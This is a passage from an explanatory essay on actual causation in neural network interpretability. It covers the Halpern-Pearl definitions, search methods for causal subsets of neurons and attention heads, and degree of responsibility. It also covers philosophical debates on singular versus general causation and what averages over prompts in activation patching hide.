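| 2001 | NP-complete if every variable has two values, otherwise Σ₂ᴾ-complete | Does not arise, because causes are always single values |
| 2005 | Σ₂ᴾ-complete | D₂ᴾ-complete |
| 2015 | NP-complete | D₁ᴾ-complete |

The two D classes add the minimality check, which has to rule out every smaller set.

These results concern the worst case, and some kinds of model are much easier. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) proves that the 2015 version takes only polynomial time in fault trees, the diagrams engineers use to show how part failures combine into system failure. The two older versions remain NP-complete there. The 2015 version is easy in trees with only AND and OR gates because repairing one part never makes another fail, so freezing parts achieves nothing. This shortcut doesn't work for neural networks, since removing N switches B on.

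### Testing every subset of a small group

If the group is small enough, an experimenter can test every subset. Yavuz measured all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets for groups of 12 neurons (internal components of the network). To choose each group, Yavuz ranked neurons by a quick estimate of their effect, measured the top-ranked ones individually, and kept the six with the largest measured effects and the next six by estimate. Yavuz changed neurons only at the last token of the prompt.

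The method finds every minimal subset that changes the answer, but only within the chosen group and for the chosen replacement values. It also leaves out freezing, which would have raised the number of combinations to 3¹² = 531,441. Without freezing, such a search can't distinguish a head with a dormant backup from two heads that both push towards "Mary" at once, because in both cases only removing the pair flips the answer.

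In the first experiment, Yavuz gave Qwen3-0.6B ten questions about capital cities, each with two options, and chose 12 neurons by the effect of setting them to zero. Zeroing all 12 cut the right option's lead in logits by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. No subset removed even half of the lead, so none was a but-for cause of the model's choice. Yavuz therefore looked for minimal subsets with at least half of the full group's effect. Each question had between 15 and 306 such subsets, and on eight of the ten questions at least two of them had no neurons in common.

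When Yavuz instead resampled the 12 neurons, replacing their activations with their values on other capital questions, the lead did not change. These activations hardly vary between questions, typically differing from their mean by 0.12 when their typical size is 2.53. Zero ablation had removed a nearly constant signal that the model needs whichever city the question is about. Whether these activations count as a cause of the size of the lead therefore depends on whether zero is a permitted value.

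The group would have passed the usual checks. It outperformed random neurons, its effects on rephrased questions closely matched those on the originals, and zeroing it cut the lead by 24% on ten new questions. But a constant signal should also transfer to new questions of the same form, so this is not evidence that the neurons store anything about particular capitals.

The second experiment used the two-step questions, such as who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, and Yavuz patched in activations from the first step. The table gives median effects as a share of the right answer's original lead, so a value above 1 means that the model now prefers the intermediate answer.

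| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions on which patching all 12 neurons changed the preferred answer | 10 of 11 | 10 of 11 | 8 of 10 |
| Size of the smallest subset that changed it (median) | 1 to 6 (4) | 1 to 8 (2) | 1 to 7 (2) |
| Effect of the group on its own question | 1.52 | 1.89 | 1.82 |
| Effect of the same neurons on other two-step questions | 0.18 | 0.09 | 0.11 |

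Twelve random neurons never changed the preferred answer. Every subset failed on the questions where the full group failed. When Yavuz rephrased a question, the subsets' ranking by effect stayed almost the same, with correlations of 0.97 to 0.98. Unlike the neurons in the first experiment, these neurons mattered much less on other questions.

Resampling activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed 85–92% of the lead this time, so part of the patching effect comes from disrupting the original answer and doesn't depend on supplying "Simba" in particular. The group seemed more likely to contain separate subsets that could each change the answer when the model was less confident. It contained such subsets on 13 of 15 questions with a lead below 4, but on only 4 of 13 with a larger lead. Yavuz chose that cut-off after seeing some of the results.

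The effect of a subset was usually close to a scaled-down sum of its neurons' individual effects. In groups like these, adding the strongest neurons first would probably find a small set that flips the answer without running 4,096 tests. But the selection method favoured neurons that matter individually and could have missed those that matter only in combination.

### Greedy and beam search

A greedy search builds up a set one step at a time and never reconsiders a step. Mechanistic Validity's *A11 — Actual Causation (Halpern-Pearl)* proposes one for circuit components. For each prompt, it would ablate every component except the candidate, then restore the ablated components until the output depends on the candidate. The script does not exist yet, so there are no results. The search could also count B as a cause even though B contributed nothing in the clean run, because ablating B flips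 the answer once N is ablated. Freezing the other components at their clean values, as the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl definition requires, avoids this.

Beam search keeps several of the most promising partial solutions at each step, so it is less short-sighted than a search that keeps only one. *Searching for Actual Causes* (Reyd, Diaconescu and Dessalles, 2025) adapts it to the 2015 definition. The algorithm needs a test of whether an intervention removes the effect and a score for how close the intervention came to removing it. In a language model, a patched run could provide the test and the logit difference the score. The algorithm runs in polynomial time and lets the user set how thorough the search is, but it can miss causes.

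Reyd and colleagues also prove that the problem splits into smaller ones without losing any causes, provided we know which variables feed into which, as we do in a neural network. They tested the method on a Boolean system of varying size, on versions of it with more than two values per variable or with randomness, and on small random causal models, but not on the components of a neural network.

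### Exact search over input features

*Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs* presents an exact algorithm, but its candidate causes are input features. The network is only the last equation, which turns the features into a score. The user must supply a separate causal model of how the features affect one another.

In its main example, a network scores a loan applicant's risk at 0.66, and anything from 0.5 up counts as high risk. The applicant has high income, high expenses, negative cashflow, no guarantor and no unsecured exposure. To test whether negative cashflow is a cause, the algorithm proceeds as follows:

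1. Change negative cashflow to "no", and leave it undecided whether each other feature is frozen or free to respond.
2. Calculate a lowest and highest possible score that covers all the remaining combinations at once.
3. If the whole range is at or above 0.5, discard all of them. If the whole range is below 0.5, the feature passes AC2.
4. Otherwise, pick one undecided feature, split the combinations into those that freeze it and those that don't, and repeat.

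The first range for negative cashflow is inconclusive, so the algorithm splits on unsecured exposure. The score falls below 0.5 only if unsecured exposure stays frozen at "no". Negative cashflow is therefore a cause, with unsecured exposure as its witness. High expenses are a cause without freezing any feature. Income is not a cause, because every range stays at or above 0.5 after two rounds of splitting.

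The algorithm tests small sets first and skips any set that contains a known cause, which enforces minimality. It returns every actual cause and, for each, a witness with as few frozen features as possible. On synthetic problems with a limit of 180 seconds, it finished every run with up to 28 features, which gives 3²⁸, or about 2.3 × 10¹³, combinations. Brute force finished every run only up to 20 features, where it took a median of 92 seconds, compared with 5.8 seconds for the new algorithm. Reyd and colleagues' search was fastest up to 10 features but timed out on every run with 16 or more. Changing the network from 96 to 8,160 hidden units made little difference, because the algorithm searches over features, not units.

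Even with a faster computer, this algorithm could not be applied directly to attention heads, because it assumes that each variable has two values. A head that is not held fixed can respond to changes in earlier heads and take values that it has on neither the clean prompt nor the contrast prompt.

### Sampling

Sampling combinations is another way to avoid trying them all. Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation*, take an average over randomly chosen causes, witnesses and replacement values instead of asking whether some witness exists. The candidate causes are variables in a causal model of the situation, not components inside a network, although neural networks can supply the model's equations.

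Their example is a bank that checks credit only for men and rejects all other loan applicants. Alice, who has bad credit, is rejected. If she had been a man, she would have failed the credit check and still been rejected, so her gender is not a but-for cause. But if we freeze the fact that she did not fail a check, changing her gender gets her the loan. No choice of frozen variables makes her credit a cause. The sampling method wrongly ranked her credit above her gender without freezing, but ranked them correctly with it.

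Under certain choices of what to sample, the exact average is positive only for actual causes. An estimate from a limited number of samples can still miss a cause that has only a few witnesses, and in the worst case sampling takes as much computation as trying everything. In a synthetic test with a one-hour limit, exact enumeration timed out at 17 variables, while sampling still identified 85% of causes correctly with 89 variables. The test favoured sampling because freezing more variables never invalidated a witness. In a neural network it can, because freezing every route from an attention head to the output hides the head's effect.

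Several of the same researchers applied the idea to attention heads in *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026). They give each head an adjustable score and draw random sets of heads, favouring heads with high scores. They patch each set, freeze a random selection of later heads, and raise the scores of heads in sets that had a large effect. The sets start large, to catch heads that matter only together, and shrink as training goes on.

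On the name task in GPT-2 small, patching the backup name movers had an average effect of 0.74, against 0.14 for the name movers. When the researchers also averaged over frozen heads, the name movers had the larger effect, 1.16 against 0.60. They tested the method on five tasks in GPT-2 small, Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Patching its top-ranked heads removed more of the behaviour than patching those chosen by faster approximate methods, and did proportionally less damage to other tasks. The method did at least as well as measuring each head exactly. The computation needed for a run does not grow with the number of heads, but the ranking is not guaranteed to be right. The scores combine many prompts, so they rank heads for a task and don't list the causes of one output.

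### Degree of responsibility

A list of causes does not distinguish a head that decided the answer alone from one of several that would each have been enough. Halpern (2018), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, describes a measure for this that he and Hana Chockler introduced in 2004. If X is a cause, its degree of responsibility is

1 / (k + 1),

where k is the smallest number of other variables that must change from their actual values before the effect depends on X. If X is not a cause, its responsibility is 0. In an election won 6–5, each of the winner's voters has responsibility 1. In one won 11–0, five others must switch before any single vote is decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6.

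Suppose three heads each add 3 to a logit difference that would otherwise be −1, so "Mary" leads by 8. Removing one head leaves a lead of 5, removing two leaves 2, and removing all three gives −1. Removing a head changes the answer only if the other two have already been removed, so each has responsibility 1/3.

| Heads in the clean run | k | Responsibility of each |
|---|---|---|
| Three heads, all needed | 0 | 1 |
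| Two heads, either enough | 1 | 1/2 |
| Three heads, any one enough | 2 | 1/3 |
| N, with B frozen at its actual value | 0 | 1 |

Under the older versions of the definition, every head in this table is a cause. The responsibility score also shows how many other components an engineer would have to alter before altering a given head made a difference. It distinguishes N, which has a dormant backup, from a head that shares the work with an active duplicate, because freezing B at its actual value does not count as a change. The scores are not shares of credit, since three heads that are all needed each have responsibility 1, for a total of 3.

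Under the 2015 version, the three redundant heads are a single joint cause, and none is a cause on its own. Taken literally, the formula would give each head 0. If we count the other two heads as the changes, each head gets 1/3 again.

The measure also doesn't account for how much each component contributes. Suppose one head adds 3 and another adds 0.1, again starting from −1. If the large head can only add 3 or 0, the small one is never decisive and has responsibility 0. If the large head can also add 0.995, the small one becomes decisive after one change and has responsibility 1/2, and it would still have 1/2 if it added only 0.01. Halpern gives a similar example in which voters control blocks of votes and can split them. A voter with one vote has responsibility 1/2 even if another voter has a thousand. As one remedy, he suggests counting how many of the possible changes would make the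 small voter decisive. If the large head could add anything from 0 to 3, the small head would be decisive over a range 0.1 wide, giving it a responsibility of about 1/30.

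## How are singular and general causal claims related?

A successful search ends with a singular claim, for example that head 9.9's activation caused the model to output "Mary" on one prompt. Researchers often want to infer a general claim about what the head does, or to use a general claim they already accept to explain a new output. Whether either step is justified depends on how singular and general claims are related, and philosophers have defended three views of that relation.

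David Lewis and Daniel Hausman held that general claims generalise over singular ones, so "smoking causes cancer" is true because of what smoking did to particular people. *Causal Generalizations and Agency* (Hausman 2010) starts from the premise that causes and effects are events. Properties, variables and kinds of event are not events, so a claim that one kind causes another must either describe some different relation or be true because of causal relations between particular events. *Causal Relata* (Hausman 2005) concludes that causal relations hold among particulars. *Singular and General Causal Relations* (Glennan 2011) defends a similar view and draws on Elizabeth Anscombe, for whom an effect is simply something that comes out of its cause. In Greek myth, Athena sprang from Zeus's head when Hephaestus split it with an axe. We can understand this story without supposing that axe blows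 to the head generally produce children.

David Hume, John Stuart Mill and Donald Davidson held that a singular causal claim is true because some general law or regularity covers it. On this view, one billiard ball's impact made another move because balls generally move when other balls hit them. Hume's reasons were mostly about knowledge. He thought we never perceive a necessary connection in a single case, so only a repeated pattern can tell us that a sequence is causal. Davidson's version is weaker. It requires that some law connect the two events, but we can know that one caused the other without knowing which law it is.

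Ellery Eells and Elliott Sober held that neither kind of claim reduces to the other. Eells gave a separate theory of each and thought that facts about one level imply very little, if anything, about the other.

### Uranium and jogging

If general causal claims generalise over singular ones, it is hard to say how many singular claims must be true for a general one to be true. Smoking causes lung cancer even though most smokers never develop it, so not every instance is needed. One instance isn't enough. *The Mishap at Reichenbach Fall* (Hitchcock 1995) borrows the example of the runner Jim Fixx, whose last run caused his death, though nobody concludes from this that jogging causes death. Some general claims are true without any instances. Eating a kilogram of uranium 235 causes death, although nobody has ever died that way. Eells made the same point with a quart of plutonium.

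Hitchcock draws a broader argument from the uranium case. "David's smoking caused his lung cancer" implies that David smoked and developed lung cancer, but "Smoking causes lung cancer" does not imply that anyone has done either. If the general claim were shorthand for a collection of singular claims, it would imply that some people have done both.

There may be no fixed number of instances that a general claim needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares causal generalisations with "mosquitos carry the West Nile virus", which is true even though most mosquitoes don't. Linguists call such sentences generics. *Generic Causation* argues that treating "smoking causes cancer" as a generic, like "dogs have tails", removes the need for exotic ideas such as causation between properties. This explains well how the claim can be true when many smokers never get cancer. It helps less with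 the claim about eating uranium, which has no instances at all, whereas some mosquitoes do carry the virus.

Glennan proposes that the uranium claim means that, for any person, if that person were to eat a kilogram of uranium 235, eating it would cause their death. This is still a generalisation over individuals, and it can be true even if nobody ever eats any. But it raises the question of what makes the claim true of Emily, who never will. The obvious answer is human physiology and the physics of chain reactions, which is close to saying that a law covers her. Glennan recognises this difficulty and argues that mechanisms can ground such counterfactuals without an appeal to general causal claims.

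Similarly, "head 9.9 would copy the name 'Ermintrude'" can be true of GPT-2 small even if nobody has run the model on a sentence containing that name. The difference between what has happened and what would happen matters less here than for uranium, because an experimenter can run the model on such a sentence.

### The golf ball

The opposite view, that a law covers every singular claim, seems to fail when a cause brings about its effect by a fluke. In an example the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits to Deborah Rosen, a golfer hits a ball into a tree, and it rebounds into the hole. Hitting the tree caused the hole-in-one, but hitting trees does not generally cause holes-in-one. In another example, someone reaches for a cigarette, knocks over a bottle of ink and stains the carpet.

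These cases refute only the idea that the general claim must use the same words as the singular one. Davidson allowed the law to describe the events differently. Perhaps any ball that hits that branch at that speed and angle, on a day with that wind, goes in the hole. But such a law may cover only one event in history, which would make it useless for prediction, one of the attractions of regularities. Anscombe also objected that Davidson gave no reason to think there is always such a law, especially if the world is not deterministic.

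A follower of Hume can allow for chance by saying that the laws are statistical. On that view, David's smoking caused his lung cancer if David smoked, he developed lung cancer, and smoking raises the probability of lung cancer. In the early 1960s, the statistician I. J. Good published a story that seems to refute this version too.

### Holmes and the boulder

Hitchcock sets Good's story at Reichenbach Fall. Moriarty has balanced a boulder on a cliff above Sherlock Holmes, and a carefully aimed push would have a 90% chance of killing Holmes. Watson arrives just in time to push it first. He can't see Holmes, so he pushes it in a random direction, which has only a 10% chance of killing him. The boulder crushes Holmes anyway.

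Two claims about this story both seem right:

- General: pushes like Watson's prevent deaths.
- Singular: Watson's push caused Holmes's death.

This is harder to explain away than the golf ball, because "cause" and "prevent" are opposites. Good's solution was that the claims are about two different relations, so they can't conflict. Sober agreed, and in Sober and Papineau's *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation* he gives another reason to separate the levels. Nancy Cartwright described a healthy plant that someone sprays with a defoliant, which cuts its chance of survival from 90% to 10%. The plant survives, but nobody would say that the spraying caused it to survive, even though the probabilities match those in Good's story, with survival in place of death. Sober concludes that probabilities alone can't define singular causation, because the same probabilities can accompany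 different singular facts.

### A change of contrast

Hitchcock's solution grew out of a problem about drug doses. Hitchcock (1993), in *A Generalized Probabilistic Theory of Causal Relevance*, supposes that patients have a 0.2 chance of recovery on a placebo, 0.4 on a moderate dose and 0.9 on a strong dose. On the usual probabilistic theory, a moderate dose causes recovery if recovery is more likely with it than without it. But "without it" covers both the placebo and the strong dose. If those are equally likely, the chance of recovery without a moderate dose is

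(0.2 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.55,

which is more than 0.4, so the moderate dose would prevent recovery. It would count as a cause of recovery only if doctors gave more than five placebos for every two strong doses. That is absurd, since the effect of the drug should depend on chemistry and physiology and not on how often doctors prescribe each dose.

The solution is to compare the moderate dose with one specified alternative at a time. It promotes recovery relative to a placebo but hinders recovery relative to a strong dose. Likewise, smoking one pack of cigarettes a day causes lung cancer relative to not smoking, but in a country where almost everyone smokes two packs, a doctor might correctly say that smoking only one prevents it.

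Hitchcock applies this to the boulder. Holmes's chance of dying is 0.9 if Moriarty pushes, 0.1 if Watson pushes, and practically zero if nobody does. "Watson's push caused Holmes's death" compares Watson's push with no push. "Pushes like Watson's prevent deaths" compares them with pushes like Moriarty's. Either comparison is available at either level:

| | Compared with nobody pushing | Compared with Moriarty pushing |
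|---|---|---|
| This push (singular) | Watson's push caused Holmes's death. | Holmes died despite Watson's push. |
| Pushes like this (general) | Such pushes cause deaths. | Such pushes prevent deaths. |

The argument depends on the claim that Holmes died despite Watson's push. This claim is singular, like the claim that the push killed him, and it sounds just as true. The two conflict as directly as the original pair. Since both are singular, distinguishing singular from general claims can't resolve their conflict, but changing the alternative to which the push is compared resolves both this conflict and the original one.

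It also explains why we don't say that spraying caused the plant in Cartwright's story to survive, since no obvious alternative would have given the plant less chance of surviving. If the gardener had nearly used a defoliant that was 99% effective, we could say that spraying the plant with the *90%* defoliant caused it to survive. Even then the sentence sounds strained, though its meaning would be clear.

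The rival explanations do worse. Sober proposed that singular causes are those connected to their effects by a physical process, as the falling boulder connects Watson's push to Holmes's death. But a physical process also connects the spraying to the plant's being alive a month later. Eells looked at how the probability of the effect changes over time. Suppose the boulder has a 98% chance of killing Holmes if it falls left and a 2% chance if it falls right. Watson's push makes a fall to the left only 8.3% likely, which gives Holmes about a 10% chance of dying, but the boulder does fall left and that chance rises to 98%. For Eells, this rise makes the push a cause. If the boulder had fallen right and killed Holmes anyway, the push would not have been a cause. Hitchcock objects that people call Watson's push a cause before hearing which way the boulder fell, and that Eells relied on those same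 judgments to motivate his theory.

The Halpern–Pearl definition gives the singular verdict through the same comparison. If we hold fixed the fact that Moriarty did not push and remove Watson's push, no boulder falls and Holmes lives. The witness is the alternative in which nobody pushes.

Hitchcock therefore treats the two levels in parallel and derives neither from the other. A singular claim describes how an outcome's probability varies for one individual, and a general claim describes the same kind of pattern without naming anyone. There is a single general pattern only if the same amount of smoking carries the same risk for people who are alike in every other relevant respect. If David and Mary ran quite different risks despite smoking the same amount and being alike in those respects, there would be no such thing as the effect of smoking on lung cancer, but David's smoking could still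 have caused his cancer.

### Two contrast prompts

The same reversal can happen in an activation patching experiment. In an invented example, a head contributes h to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

Y := −0.5 + h

On the clean prompt, h is 1, so Y is 0.5 and the model narrowly favors "Mary". One contrast prompt has three unrelated names, and the head's activation on it carries no information about Mary or John. Another has the same two names in a simpler sentence, where the head attends more strongly to "Mary".

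| Source of the replacement | h′ | Y after patching | Effect on the clean prompt | Singular claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated names | 0 | −0.5 | 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 | The head's activation caused "Mary" to win. |
| Simpler sentence | 3 | 2.5 | 0.5 − 2.5 = −2 | "Mary" won despite the head's activation. |

The head is like Watson's push, which is worse for Holmes than no push but better than Moriarty's. If the numbers were the same on every prompt of this form, the average effect would also change sign with the contrast. One research team could correctly report that the head supports the right name, while another, using a different contrast, could correctly report that it works against it. If one team had studied a single prompt and the other ten thousand, readers might wrongly attribute the disagreement to the difference between singular and general claims.

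### Actual causes and tendencies

In a 2001 paper on causal generalisations and advice, Hitchcock argued that the distinction between singular and general runs two other distinctions together. Sikorski (2021), in *Minimal Theory of Causation and Causal Distinctions*, gives Hitchcock's examples. Actual claims imply that the cause and the effect occurred, whereas tendency claims don't. Narrow claims concern one event or a uniform population, and wide claims concern a broad, mixed one. Each combination has a counterpart for a network:

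| | Narrow | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| **Actual** | David's smoking caused him to develop lung cancer. / Head 9.9's activation caused "Mary" to win on this prompt. | Every year, smoking causes thousands of new cases of lung cancer. / Head 9.9's activation caused the right name to win on 900 of these 1,000 prompts. |
| **Tendency** | David is the sort of person for whom smoking tends to cause lung cancer. / On this prompt, head 9.9's activation makes the model more likely to sample "Mary". | Smoking causes lung cancer. / Head 9.9 moves names to the output. |

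Wide actual claims are easily mistaken for claims about wide tendencies. A count of 900 prompts out of 1,000 covers only runs that took place, and we can't draw conclusions from it alone about prompts that nobody ran. The claim "head 9.9 moves names" does apply to those prompts.

Jakob replied in 2006 that the old distinction between singular and general claims is enough. He relies on a regularity theory, on which a cause is an indispensable part of some set of conditions that together guarantee the effect. A claim is singular if it refers to particular events that stand in a causal relation, and general otherwise. The claim that David is the sort of person for whom smoking tends to cause cancer refers to no such events, so it is general. For Jakob, one case of cancer differs from thousands only in number.

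Sikorski responds with the example that Scarlett Johansson is the sort of person for whom grass pollen tends to cause a rash. On Jakob's analysis, this means that pollen is causally relevant to rashes and that Johansson meets all the other conditions for getting one. But Jakob takes "grass pollen causes skin rash" to mean only the first of these, so one allergic person would be enough to make the general claim true, which Sikorski thinks is far too easy. The example isn't decisive, because people accept some generics with few instances, such as the one about mosquitoes and the virus. Still, the objection applies well to networks. If a head had to supply a name on only one prompt for "this head supplies names" to be true, almost any head would have that function. Sikorski accepts Jakob's point that wide and narrow claims don't describe different kinds of causation, but thinks the distinction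 is still useful for deciding which claims make good advice.

### Net and component effects

Specifying the alternative doesn't remove every apparent conflict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a case from Germund Hesslow in which birth control pills can cause thrombosis (blood clots) but also prevent pregnancy, which can cause thrombosis too. With the right probabilities, the two effects cancel, and a woman's chance of thrombosis is the same whether or not she takes the pill. It then seems true both that the pills cause thrombosis and that they have no effect on it, even though both claims compare taking the pill with not taking it.

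Hitchcock (2001), in *A Tale of Two Effects*, resolves this by distinguishing net effects from component effects. A net effect is the difference a cause makes by all routes together, while a component effect is the difference it makes along one route. The pills have no net effect on thrombosis, but they have a positive component effect along the direct route and a negative one through pregnancy.

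Another example from Hitchcock lets us calculate each part. Some Princeton alumni argued that access to contraception causes sexual activity, which causes pregnancy, so access to contraception causes pregnancy. Suppose that access raises the chance that a student is sexually active from 0.4 to 0.5, and the chance that an active student uses contraception from 0.4 to 0.8. An active student's chance of pregnancy over a year is 0.05 with contraception and 0.7 without it.

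| What changes | Chance of pregnancy |
|---|---|
| Nothing (no access) | 0.4 × (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.176 |
| Only sexual activity | 0.5 × (0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.7) = 0.22 |
| Only use of contraception | 0.4 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.072 |
| Both (access) | 0.5 × (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.7) = 0.09 |

If we grant the alumni's first premise, they were right about one component effect, but the net effect of access is to halve the chance of pregnancy.

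A network can have the same structure. In the invented network with an eraser, the head N has a component effect of 3 on its direct route to the output, a component effect of −3 through the eraser, and a net effect of 0. An ordinary patch measures the total effect, which is a net effect, and path patching measures component effects. Two researchers could therefore patch the same head on the same prompt, with the same contrast prompt, and disagree about whether it does anything because one of them measured a single route. Both results describe one run, so the distinction between singular and general claims does not explain the disagreement.

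It may be a mistake to ask which of these is the head's real effect. In *Of Humean Bondage*, Hitchcock (2003) argues that there is no single relation called causation for philosophers to analyse. The index of Judea Pearl's *Causality* has entries for definitions of total effect, direct effect, indirect effect, actual cause and several others, but none for Pearl's own definition of causation. On this view, a theory has to say which relation it describes and what that relation is useful for. The net effect is what matters for deciding whether to delete a head, but tracing how the network computes its answer also requires the components.

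### From one prompt to other prompts

A network has the same weights on every prompt, so every singular claim about it rests on general equations. Running the same text with the same patch gives the same logits every time. Anyone who has the weights therefore has the full covering law that Davidson could only assume. Hitchcock's uniformity condition also holds, because a patch changes the output in the same way on any two prompts that give the patched component the same starting value and all the other components the same activations.

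Followers of Hume are right about networks in the sense that a general law covers each singular causal claim. The network's equations imply that changing the head from h to h′ has exactly this result whenever the other components have exactly these activations. But this law, like the one in Davidson's golf example, is of little help to a researcher who wants to generalise, because one prompt may be the only realistic text on which those conditions hold.

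Suppose, for example, that a head adds 1 to the score of the first name in a sentence, but only when the sentence contains the word "drink". Our prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and "John" would lead "Mary" by 0.5 without the head. The head is therefore a but-for cause of "Mary" winning. It would be wrong to conclude that the head supplies the recipient's name, since it would add 1 to "John" in "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", and would do nothing if the gift were a basketball. A researcher who had seen only the first prompt would have no reason to choose the true generalisation about the head over many others that fit it.

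Yavuz's two-step questions are a real example. The neurons that Yavuz chose for one question usually changed the model's answer to it but had little effect on its answers to the others, so they were not a general mechanism for answering questions in two steps.

### From a known role to one output

A general causal claim does not establish a singular one, even when events of both kinds occurred. Head 9.9 may be a name mover, and it may have attended to "Mary" on a prompt that the model answered with "Mary", without having caused that answer. Inferring that it did has the same form as the statistical version of Hume's view, on which smoking caused David's cancer because smoking causes cancer, David smoked and David developed cancer. Sober objects that smoking may have increased Harry's risk of a heart attack, and Harry may have had one, but something else may have caused it.

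The table shows three invented prompts. On each one, a name mover adds 1 to the lead of "Mary", and "Mary" wins. Another head adds a different amount on each prompt. Neither head affects the other, and the only value that can replace either head's contribution is 0.

| Lead of "Mary" without either head | Name mover | Other head | Lead | Lead without the name mover | Lead without the other head | Name mover's status for "Mary" winning (2015 definition) |
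|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | Cause |
| −0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Part of a joint cause |
| −1.5 | 1 | 3 | 2.5 | 1.5 | −0.5 | Not part of a cause |

On the third prompt, the other head is enough by itself to determine the output, and the name mover only widens the gap. The name mover has the same role and activation as on the first prompt, so the difference between the two prompts is in the rest of the network.

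Glennan distinguishes producing an effect from making a difference to it, which the tempting argument conflates. In a firing squad, one soldier's shot may produce a fatal wound without making a difference to whether the prisoner dies, because the other shots were enough. A name mover's role and attention pattern are good evidence that it produced part of the score for "Mary", but they don't establish that it made a difference to which name scored highest. Glennan also reports Federica Russo and Jon Williamson's argument that doctors need both sorts of evidence. To conclude that a heart attack killed a patient, they need to know that it could have done so through a biological mechanism and that it made a difference to the patient's death.

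A general role is still evidence about a single case. Sober calls the link the Connecting Principle: if an event of type C precedes an event of type E, the claim that one caused the other has more support the stronger C is as a general cause of E. Sober measures that strength as the average difference C makes to the probability of E, weighting each set of background conditions by how common it is. (Philosophers disagree about whether C must also raise the probability in all of them.) If Harry smoked and also ate a lot of cholesterol, and these are the only two possible causes, smoking is the better-supported explanation of his heart attack when

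P(heart attack | smoking, low cholesterol) > P(heart attack | no smoking, high cholesterol).

Both factors together may have even more support than either alone, and Sober allows that answer where it is a candidate.

Sober adds that the comparison should use everything we know about Harry. If we know his age, weight and diet, the relevant population is people like him in those respects, not all adults. For a head in a network, each fact about the prompt also narrows the population, from English sentences to sentences with two names, and then to sentences in which the repeated name comes second. An investigator with only a saved answer and published facts about the head has to estimate from the narrowest population those facts allow, while one who has the weights and the full prompt can narrow the population to that prompt alone and patch the head.

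## What does an average over many prompts hide?

An experimenter who patches head 9.9 on a thousand prompts gets a thousand numbers and usually reports only their mean. Very different sets of numbers can have the same mean. The average effect therefore does not determine what the head did on any particular prompt, and it may not determine which general claim about the head is true.

### Per-prompt and average effects

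To treat every prompt alike, the experimenter needs a contrast rule, which assigns a contrast prompt to each clean prompt. One possible rule is to swap in three unrelated names. For a head H and a prompt x, let h′(x) be the head's activation on the contrast prompt that the rule assigns to x. The per-prompt effect is:

d(x) = m(x) − m(x with do(H = h′(x)))

Here m is the right name's lead over the wrong one, in logits. The effect is positive if the head's own activation gives the right name a bigger lead than the replacement does. If the experimenter gives each prompt x a probability p(x), the average effect is:

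average effect = sum over all x of p(x) × d(x)

With equally probable prompts, this is the ordinary mean.

Statisticians similarly distinguish the individual causal effect from the average treatment effect. Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026), in *From Type to Token*, write the individual effect for a person q as Y_q(1) − Y_q(0), the outcome with the treatment minus the outcome without it. A clinical trial can estimate only the average of these effects across many people. Delbianco and colleagues argue that this average stops representing any actual individual when effects vary without limit. It can also fail to represent anyone even when the variation is limited. In the invented example below, three heads have the same average effect over ten prompts, but only head A has that effect on any of them.

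| Head | Per-prompt effects | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 on all ten prompts | 0.6 |
| B | 1 on six prompts, 0 on four | (6 × 1 + 4 × 0) / 10 = 0.6 |
| C | 2 on four prompts, −1/3 on six | (4 × 2 − 6 × 1/3) / 10 = 0.6 |

Head A helps the right name a little on every prompt. Head B helps on some prompts and does nothing on others. Head C helps a great deal on four prompts, but on the other six, replacing its activation would increase the right name's lead. The average is enough to calculate how much total lead the model would lose if an engineer replaced a head on all ten prompts, but understanding what the head does requires the individual numbers.

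### Four standards for a general cause

Philosophers ran into this problem when they tried to define a general cause as something that raises the probability of its effect. Smoking might raise the probability of lung cancer by different amounts in different people, and might lower it in a few. The definition therefore has to specify the background conditions in which the probability must rise. For a network, each prompt can serve as a background condition, and the right name's lead can take the place of the probability.

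Nancy Cartwright and Ellery Eells required unanimity, meaning that a cause must raise the probability of its effect in every background condition. Brian Skyrms and Elliott Sober required a cause to raise the probability in at least one condition and lower it in none. One could also require a cause to raise the probability in a majority of conditions. John Dupré required only that a cause raise the probability on average, in a sample that fairly represents the population.

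| Standard | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimity: helps on every prompt | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| No reversals: helps on at least one prompt, hurts on none | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Simple majority: helps on more than half the prompts | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Average: helps on average | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Hitchcock reads Dupré's proposal as a weighted majority rule, in which each condition counts in proportion to how common it is and how large the effect is there. For head C, the four prompts on which it helps have a total weight of 4 × 0.1 × 2 = 0.8, and the six on which it hurts have 6 × 0.1 × 1/3 = 0.2, so the head has a weighted majority of 80%. The difference between the two weights, 0.6, is the average effect, so the weighted majority and the average always agree about whether a head helps. Head C fails a majority rule only if every prompt counts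 equally.

Dupré (1990), in *Probabilistic Causality*, defends averaging with an example in which smoking multiplies the risk of lung cancer by 12 on average but lowers it for a small minority of people with a particular constitution. Unanimity implies that "smoking causes lung cancer" is then false. Since nobody can rule out such a minority, unanimity also implies that we have no good reason to believe the claim.

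Eells replied that a causal claim is always about a population. On his view, smoking causes cancer among people without the unusual constitution, prevents it among people with it, and is a "mixed" cause in the population as a whole. Dupré objects that we would then not know which population our claims applied to until we had found every relevant factor. If 31 yes-or-no factors affect heart attacks, they give 2³¹ combinations, or about 2 billion. That is the same order as the number of human beings, so each uniform group would contain about one person. Eells's "mixed" category is also coarse, because it includes both heads B and C, although only head C ever works against the right name.

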